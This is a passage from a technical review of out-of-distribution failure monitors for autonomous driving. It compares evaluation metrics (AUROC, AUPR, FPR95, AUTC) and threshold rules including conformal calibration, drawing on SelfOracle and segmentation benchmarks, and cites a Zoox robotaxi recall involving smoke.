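| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to the side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading differs by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touches the road boundary when the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

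Circularity can't explain the result for road boundaries, where the outside monitor still performs better. The result for road users is less conclusive because both monitors are mediocre and the table has no combined version to show whether the features would help.

#### Turning and driving straight

The high scores for heading errors are also misleading because a monitor can score well just by detecting turns, where these errors are much more common than on straight roads. The driving command alone reaches an AUROC of 0.795 because it indicates when the car is about to turn. Among strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every monitor performs close to chance.

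For example, suppose that 2% of 800 straight-driving frames are failures, as are 40% of 200 turning frames. A monitor gives every turning frame a score of 1 and every straight-driving frame a score of 0. Within each group, all frames have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 1,000 frames, the AUROC is 0.85, because 80 of the 96 failures are in turns and 784 of the 904 successes are in straight driving.

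This monitor is somewhat useful because it identifies a risky kind of driving, but it can't identify which turns the car should refuse. For sideways errors, the best AUROC falls from 0.909 over all paths to about 0.70 on strongly curved ones. The same confound could affect any test that mixes easy and hard conditions, including the fog and night tests. Reporting AUROC separately for each condition would reveal it.

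The audit covers only two systems and uses fairly simple probes. Its tests are open-loop, so VAD's plans never moved the car, and a plan that differs from the human's may still have been safe. For LaneSegNet, the failure measure leaves out lanes that the network missed or detected where none existed. The results do not rule out useful internal features elsewhere, but they set a standard that was not applied to earlier monitors, including SelfOracle and ThirdEye.

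### What public roads show

The clearest case from a deployed fleet involves an empty Zoox robotaxi that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator.

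Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles. The recall's official title, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), names two different failures, one of detection and one of response. The perception networks may have missed the smoke, or they may have recognised it but the planner had no suitable response. An OOD alarm could have helped in the first case and perhaps in the second, but the chronology of the event does not show which occurred.

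The recall also does not show that smoke is rare enough to leave to an OOD detector. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* quotes a letter to the industry from Jonathan Morrison, head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. On this view, developers should train and test their systems on such scenes, with an OOD detector as at most a backup.

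TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026) reports a patent application from Amazon for a self-driving system that recognises when it encounters something on the road that it has not seen before. The application describes a design, but is not evidence that Amazon's cars use it or that it works.

None of the studies above evaluates an OOD score on a deployed fleet. The driving tests ran in simulators, and the tests on real images used recordings. A single vehicle recall can't replace a fleet evaluation, because it doesn't show what share of dangerous errors a score would have caught or how many false alarms it would have raised per hour of driving. Companies may have measured both without publishing the results. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide when their cars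 are safe enough.

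## How thresholds and metrics change the ranking

In the original 2019 SelfOracle experiment, two versions of the monitor had the same AUROC, but at one setting the first caught five times as many failures as the second. Stocco and Calzana ran 72 two-lap simulations in the Udacity driving simulator, with three steering networks on three tracks. For each network and track, one simulation repeated the sunny training conditions. The other seven added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined the cycle with one kind of weather. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds.

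They then cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only in a window that ended 50 frames (more than four seconds) before the car crashed or left the road. Later alarms did not count because they left too little time to react. An alarm in a window with no failure soon after it counted as a false alarm, even in heavy snow.

The table shows the results for DAVE-2, one of the steering networks. Every version except DeepRoad scores frames by reconstruction error. DeepRoad, an older method, compares image features with those of the training images. The targets are the false alarm rates that the fitted Gamma curve should give in normal conditions.

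| Version | AUROC | AUPR | Failures caught, 5% target | Failures caught, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (predicts each frame from earlier ones) | 0.903 | 0.357 | 8% | 4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.902 | 0.354 | 76% | 55% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.891 | 0.336 | 70% | 55% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.891 | 0.330 | 53% | 11% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.821 | 0.290 | 3% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.780 | 0.198 | 33% | 22% |

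The LSTM has the highest AUROC and AUPR but catches fewer than one in ten failures at either target, while DeepRoad, which has the lowest AUROC and AUPR, catches several times as many.

Across all three steering networks, the variational autoencoder caught 77% of failures at the 5% target and 56% at the 1% target. The paper's introduction lists the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its results table lists a rate of 4.6% at the 5% target.

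### Same curve, different points

An ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold moves the detector up and to the right along the curve. AUROC summarizes the whole curve, but a car can use only the small part at the left, where false alarms are rare. The curves are steep there, so a small change in the false alarm rate can change recall a lot.

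The next table shows where the two autoencoders with an AUROC of 0.891 ended up.

| Version and target | Failures caught | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, sunny laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, 1% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Deep, 5% | 53.1% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Simple, 1% | 55.1% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Simple, 5% | 70.4% | 12.2% | 5.0% |

In changed conditions, the deep autoencoder at the 5% target and the simple one at the 1% target have nearly the same detection and false-alarm rates, so most of the difference between them in the first table comes from where the threshold landed. The convolutional autoencoder's threshold was so strict that its false-alarm rate was only 0.5% at the 5% target, and its detection rate was still low at that point. The LSTM had a similar problem, and a looser threshold would have helped both.

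On the sunny laps, however, the simple autoencoder is clearly better. It catches 55% of failures with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, while the deep one catches 53% with a rate of 4.1%. An hour has about 1,200 three-second windows, so these rates amount to about 2 and 49 false alarms an hour. Whether the two versions perform equally well therefore depends on which normal driving is used to measure false alarms.

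The published rates also leave out repeated alarms. After a false alarm, Stocco and Calzana ignored alarms in the windows that directly followed, reasoning that the car would already be responding. The DAVE-2 drives had 4,282 normal windows in changed conditions, but the simple autoencoder's results at the 5% target include only 2,137 of them. If the others were all repeated alarms, the monitor raised an alarm in 56% of the normal windows, not 12%. No ROC curve through that point could have an area of 0.891, so the AUROC values presumably leave out repeats too.

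AUPR is much lower than AUROC because failures were rare. Only 196 windows, 4.4% of the total, preceded a failure, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.04. At the 5% target, the simple autoencoder raised 138 correct alarms and 260 false ones, a precision of 35%. AUROC is calculated from the rates within each class, so it doesn't reflect how many windows each class has. Blum and colleagues judged ROC metrics unsuitable for Fishyscapes for this reason and ranked its methods by average precision.

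### Ways to set the threshold

| Rule | Data it needs | Usable before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted distribution | Scores from normal driving | Yes |
| ID quantile | Held-out scores from normal driving | Yes |
| Youden's J | Scores from normal driving and from labelled failures | Yes, if the failures are not part of the final test |
| Best F1 on the test set | The test labels | No |

A fitted distribution, such as SelfOracle's Gamma curve, can estimate a very low false alarm rate from limited data, but only if its tail is accurate. In the DAVE-2 test, the LSTM raised no false alarms on the sunny laps, although the target rate was 5%. This may be because the monitor averages the error over several frames, which reduces its spread, while the curve describes errors on single frames.

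A threshold can be set at a quantile of the in-distribution (ID) scores without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. The developer scores held-out normal frames and picks the value that 95% of the scores fall below. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as the typical choice in evaluations. The threshold becomes unreliable when the target false-alarm rate is very low, because only a few frames determine the extreme quantiles.

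Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, and the developer picks the threshold that maximises it. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, averages the miss rate and the false alarm rate at each threshold and reports the lowest result. That average equals (1 − J)/2, so minimising it gives the same threshold. J does not depend on prevalence, so if one frame in a thousand is OOD, maximising J weights a missed OOD frame 999 times as heavily as a false alarm.

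J also requires recorded failures, which are scarce. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses simulated cars partly because real driving data rarely contain safety violations. Simulated failures can supply the missing examples, but the threshold then depends on how realistic they are.

By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan computes its component scores at the threshold that gives each method's best F1 on the test set. This treats all methods equally, but the scores don't show how hard each method's threshold is to find.

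*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) measures how the threshold rule affects two OOD detectors on small photographs. ODIN adjusts the image and the logits, then uses the softmax scores. SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between images. The table gives the share of OOD images missed.

| Threshold | ODIN, everyday images | ODIN, house numbers | SNGP, everyday images | SNGP, house numbers |
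|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on each test set, so that both error rates are equal | 4.7% | 18.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Accepts 95% of ID images | 4.3% | 50.9% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Tuned on a separate OOD set | 0.5% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

With the threshold set on ID images alone, ODIN misses half of the house numbers, far more than when the threshold is tuned on the test data. Setting the threshold on the separate OOD set gives low miss rates, but ODIN then wrongly flags 20% of ID images and SNGP 16%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a benchmark should use one threshold for all its OOD sets, chosen without looking at any of them.

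Fitting the score itself to the test conditions causes a similar problem. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a detector that, at a fixed acceptance rate for ID images, missed 4.98% of OOD images in the original evaluation and 35.32% of held-out OOD images.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to the ID quantile. The developer sorts n scores from held-out normal frames from lowest to highest, chooses a false alarm rate α, and uses the score at position

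k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A higher score triggers an alarm.

Suppose nine calibration frames have scores of 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.52, and α is 20%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.40. A new frame with a score of 0.45 triggers an alarm.

The guarantee requires the new normal frame and the calibration frames to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, a 2 in 10 chance. This holds for any score and any distribution, and ties can only make alarms rarer. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 calibration frames.

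The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it too, even though it couldn't tell unfamiliar frames from familiar ones. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that the actual rate for one calibration set follows a known Beta distribution. With 1,000 frames and a 5% target, it will usually lie between about 4% and 6%. In the paper's test with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images, the spread of false-alarm rates matched the theory.

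A stricter correction, proposed for safety certification, ensures with a chosen probability, such as 99%, that the estimated false alarm rate is not too low. On a benchmark of image classifiers, this usually lowers AUROC by one to two points. In one of the benchmark's tests, the five best scores differ by only 0.6 points. The correction lowers them all by similar amounts, so it rarely changes their order, but its size suggests that such small leads deserve little confidence.

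Developers can also apply the rule to dangerous cases, to limit missed alarms. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) sets a target miss rate of at most 5% and uses only about 30 labelled cases. If the monitor warns whenever the score is at least as high as the lowest of the 30 scores, it misses a new exchangeable case with a probability of at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%. This limit applies to each case separately, and misses may come in clusters. The paper therefore describes the guarantee as more reassuring for an individual user than for a company with a large fleet.

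### Why video breaks the guarantee

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would produce a sequence that no camera could record. At ten frames a second, an hour of calibration video has 36,000 frames but far fewer independent scenes, because each frame looks almost like the one before.

Suppose 5% of normal drives take place at dusk, every frame of these drives scores above the threshold, and no other frame does. The long-run false alarm rate is 5%, but a driver would experience a constant alarm on about one drive in twenty and none on the rest. If the calibration data came from a single afternoon, they would include no dusk, and the threshold could be much too low.

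One remedy is to treat a whole drive as one data point. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of robot arms, smooths the score over time and keeps only its maximum for each run. The conformal threshold then limits the share of normal runs with any false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also gives a guarantee per run, but its threshold varies during the task. *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* (2024) likewise requires only that whole trajectories be exchangeable, not moments within one.

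Limiting false alarms to 1% of drives takes at least 99 calibration drives, however many frames each contains. Those drives must also resemble future ones. According to the study of robot arms, changing surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors break this assumption in practice.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* calibrates the threshold that decides which of an object detector's boxes to keep, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate calibration for night restored the limit, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image. These results are for ordinary objects, not OOD alarms, but an OOD monitor's threshold also depends on conditions matching those used for calibration. A guarantee based on that assumption is of limited use because the monitor is meant to detect changes in conditions.

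### When unfamiliar frames are rare

Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and one frame in a thousand is OOD. Of 100,000 frames, 100 are OOD, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ID frames, or 4,995. Its precision is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%, so about 98% of flagged frames are false alarms. The table shows how low the FPR must be for most flagged frames to be OOD.

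| FPR | Precision | ID frames flagged per hour, at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 4 |

The last column counts flagged frames before any smoothing. The 1,800 frames could be one three-minute false alarm or hundreds of brief ones, and the FPR would be the same in both cases.

The prevalence of OOD frames can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a stricter monitor than this one has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%. In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD frames, this monitor has an F1 of 0.92 and the stricter one 0.75. With one OOD frame in a thousand, their F1 scores fall to 0.03 and 0.46. Choosing by F1 on a benchmark with equal classes would therefore favor the monitor that is much less precise on the road.

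### Two quantities called FPR95

FPR95 is either the share of ID cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD cases, or the share of OOD cases missed when it is set to accept 95% of ID cases. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two quantities separate names and notes that papers switch between them without explanation, even when citing one another.

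The difference can be extreme. Suppose two monitors each score 100 ID frames and 100 OOD frames. Monitor A scores 90 of the OOD frames above every ID frame, but scores the other 10, which perhaps contain small obstacles, below every ID frame. Monitor B scores 90 of the ID frames below every OOD frame, but scores the other 10, perhaps taken in tunnels, above every OOD frame.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
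|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ID frames flagged when it catches 95% of OOD frames | 100% | 10% |
| OOD frames missed when it accepts 95% of ID frames | 10% | 100% |

The first test requires each monitor to catch 95 OOD frames. To do that, monitor A has to flag five that score below every ID frame, so it flags all the ID frames too. The second test allows each monitor to flag only five ID frames. To stay within that limit, monitor B has to set its threshold above every OOD frame, so it catches none of them. Monitor B is therefore far better on the first test, and monitor A is far better on the second.

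The driving benchmarks use both definitions.

| Benchmark | What the threshold fixes at 95% | Error reported as FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan | Anomalous pixels caught | Normal pixels flagged |
| Keser and colleagues' frame tests | ID frames accepted | OOD frames accepted |
| The box test introduced with VOS | ID boxes accepted | OOD boxes accepted |

*Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) follows SegmentMeIfYouCan. Keser and colleagues give familiar images the higher score, but reversing the sign of the score would not change their FPR95, because the metric's definition depends only on which class is held at a 95% true positive rate.

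Papers outside driving are still inconsistent about whether they fix ID or OOD cases at 95%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, an influential 2017 paper, fixes ID images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, cites that paper for the metric but fixes OOD cases. Of two other papers from May 2026, *What Information Matters?* fixes OOD cases and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* fixes ID cases.

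Even a very low FPR95 can be too high for a car. The top methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track flag about 0.1% of normal road pixels. If road covers 39% of a two-megapixel image, that is about 780 pixels, enough for 15 false obstacles of 50 pixels each.

### How often the metrics disagree

In Chan and colleagues' first results for the obstacle track, a method that fills in the road had a higher average precision than resynthesis (53% against 37%), but also a much higher FPR95 (47% against 5%). Much like monitor A, the road method ranked most obstacle pixels well and a minority very badly. Resynthesis would be better for a car that had to catch nearly every obstacle pixel, but it was much worse at finding whole obstacles, with a mean component F1 of 10% against 40%.

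In the anomaly track's November 2023 leaderboard, reproduced in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), the top method depended on the metric. RbA had the highest average precision (94.5%), ContMAV the lowest FPR95 (3.8%), and EAM the best average overlap with the true objects (67.1%).

Metrics do not always disagree this much. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores for image classifiers in 48 settings. In 83% of the settings, the best score by AUGRC, which averages undetected errors over all thresholds, was also in the top group by FPR95. This is decent evidence that a good score often stays good when the metric changes. However, the top groups averaged 4.1 scores under FPR95 and 2.5 under AUGRC, and the larger FPR95 groups made overlap more likely.

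### Proposed replacements

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC ignores the distance between ID and OOD scores. If every ID frame scores 0.49 and every OOD frame 0.51, AUROC is 1, but a threshold set slightly too low or too high would make the detector flag every frame or none. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. It requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is 0 for a detector that scores every ID frame 0 and every OOD frame 1, and 0.5 for an uninformative one.

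The area under the false alarm curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the mean OOD score. The formula therefore simplifies to

AUTC = ½ (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)

AUTC depends only on the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score, so a detector that separates the two groups perfectly can get a worse AUTC than one that doesn't. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.50, but its AUTC is 0.49. A detector that gives 90% of ID frames a 0 and 10% a 1, and does the reverse for OOD frames, gets a much better AUTC of 0.10, even though it has a 10% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate at any threshold between 0 and 1.

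Stretching the first detector's scores to 0 and 1 would reduce its AUTC to 0 without changing which frames it can separate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to rescaling, which is a serious problem for energies and distances because they have no natural upper limit. They also recommend reporting the two areas separately, along with both error rates at a fixed threshold, because AUTC weights misses and false alarms equally.

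Their results show why the fixed threshold is needed. On the everyday images, SNGP has a better AUTC (0.26) than ODIN (0.34). But when both accept 95% of ID images, SNGP misses 14.1% of the OOD images and ODIN only 4.3%. AUTC has had some uptake outside driving. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes it alongside AUROC and FPR95.

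Alarms per hour or per kilometre would be easier to interpret. SelfOracle's paper does not report them, but its window rates allow a rough estimate. On the sunny laps, the simple autoencoder at the 1% target raised about 2.4 false alarms an hour. At the simulator's top speed of 48 km/h, that is one every 20 kilometres. The deep autoencoder at the 5% target raised about one per kilometre.

Calculating these rates requires a rule for when successive flagged frames count as one alarm, and the results depend on the route and the weather. A rate per kilometre also penalises a monitor tested in slow traffic. If alarms occur independently, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm. Any report of the rate must also give the share of hazards caught in time, because a monitor that rarely raises an alarm will have few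 false alarms even if it misses most hazards.

*OOD-RL-Bench* measures the delay before detection as well as AUROC and FPR95. For simple anomalies, the same few detectors do best on all three. For harder ones, a developer has to decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* instead expresses the trade-off as λ, the number of false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one miss. The aim is to minimise λ × misses + false alarms. If a box has a probability p of showing a real object, discarding it adds λp to the expected total, and keeping it adds 1 − p. The system should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 5% when λ = 19.

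The same formula could set the threshold for an OOD alarm. The developer would then have to choose explicitly how to weigh missed OOD frames against false alarms, a choice that F1 and Youden's J leave implicit. But the formula needs a reliable probability that a frame is OOD. The object detector can learn its probabilities from labelled boxes, whereas a developer has no representative sample of OOD frames and can only guess how common they are.
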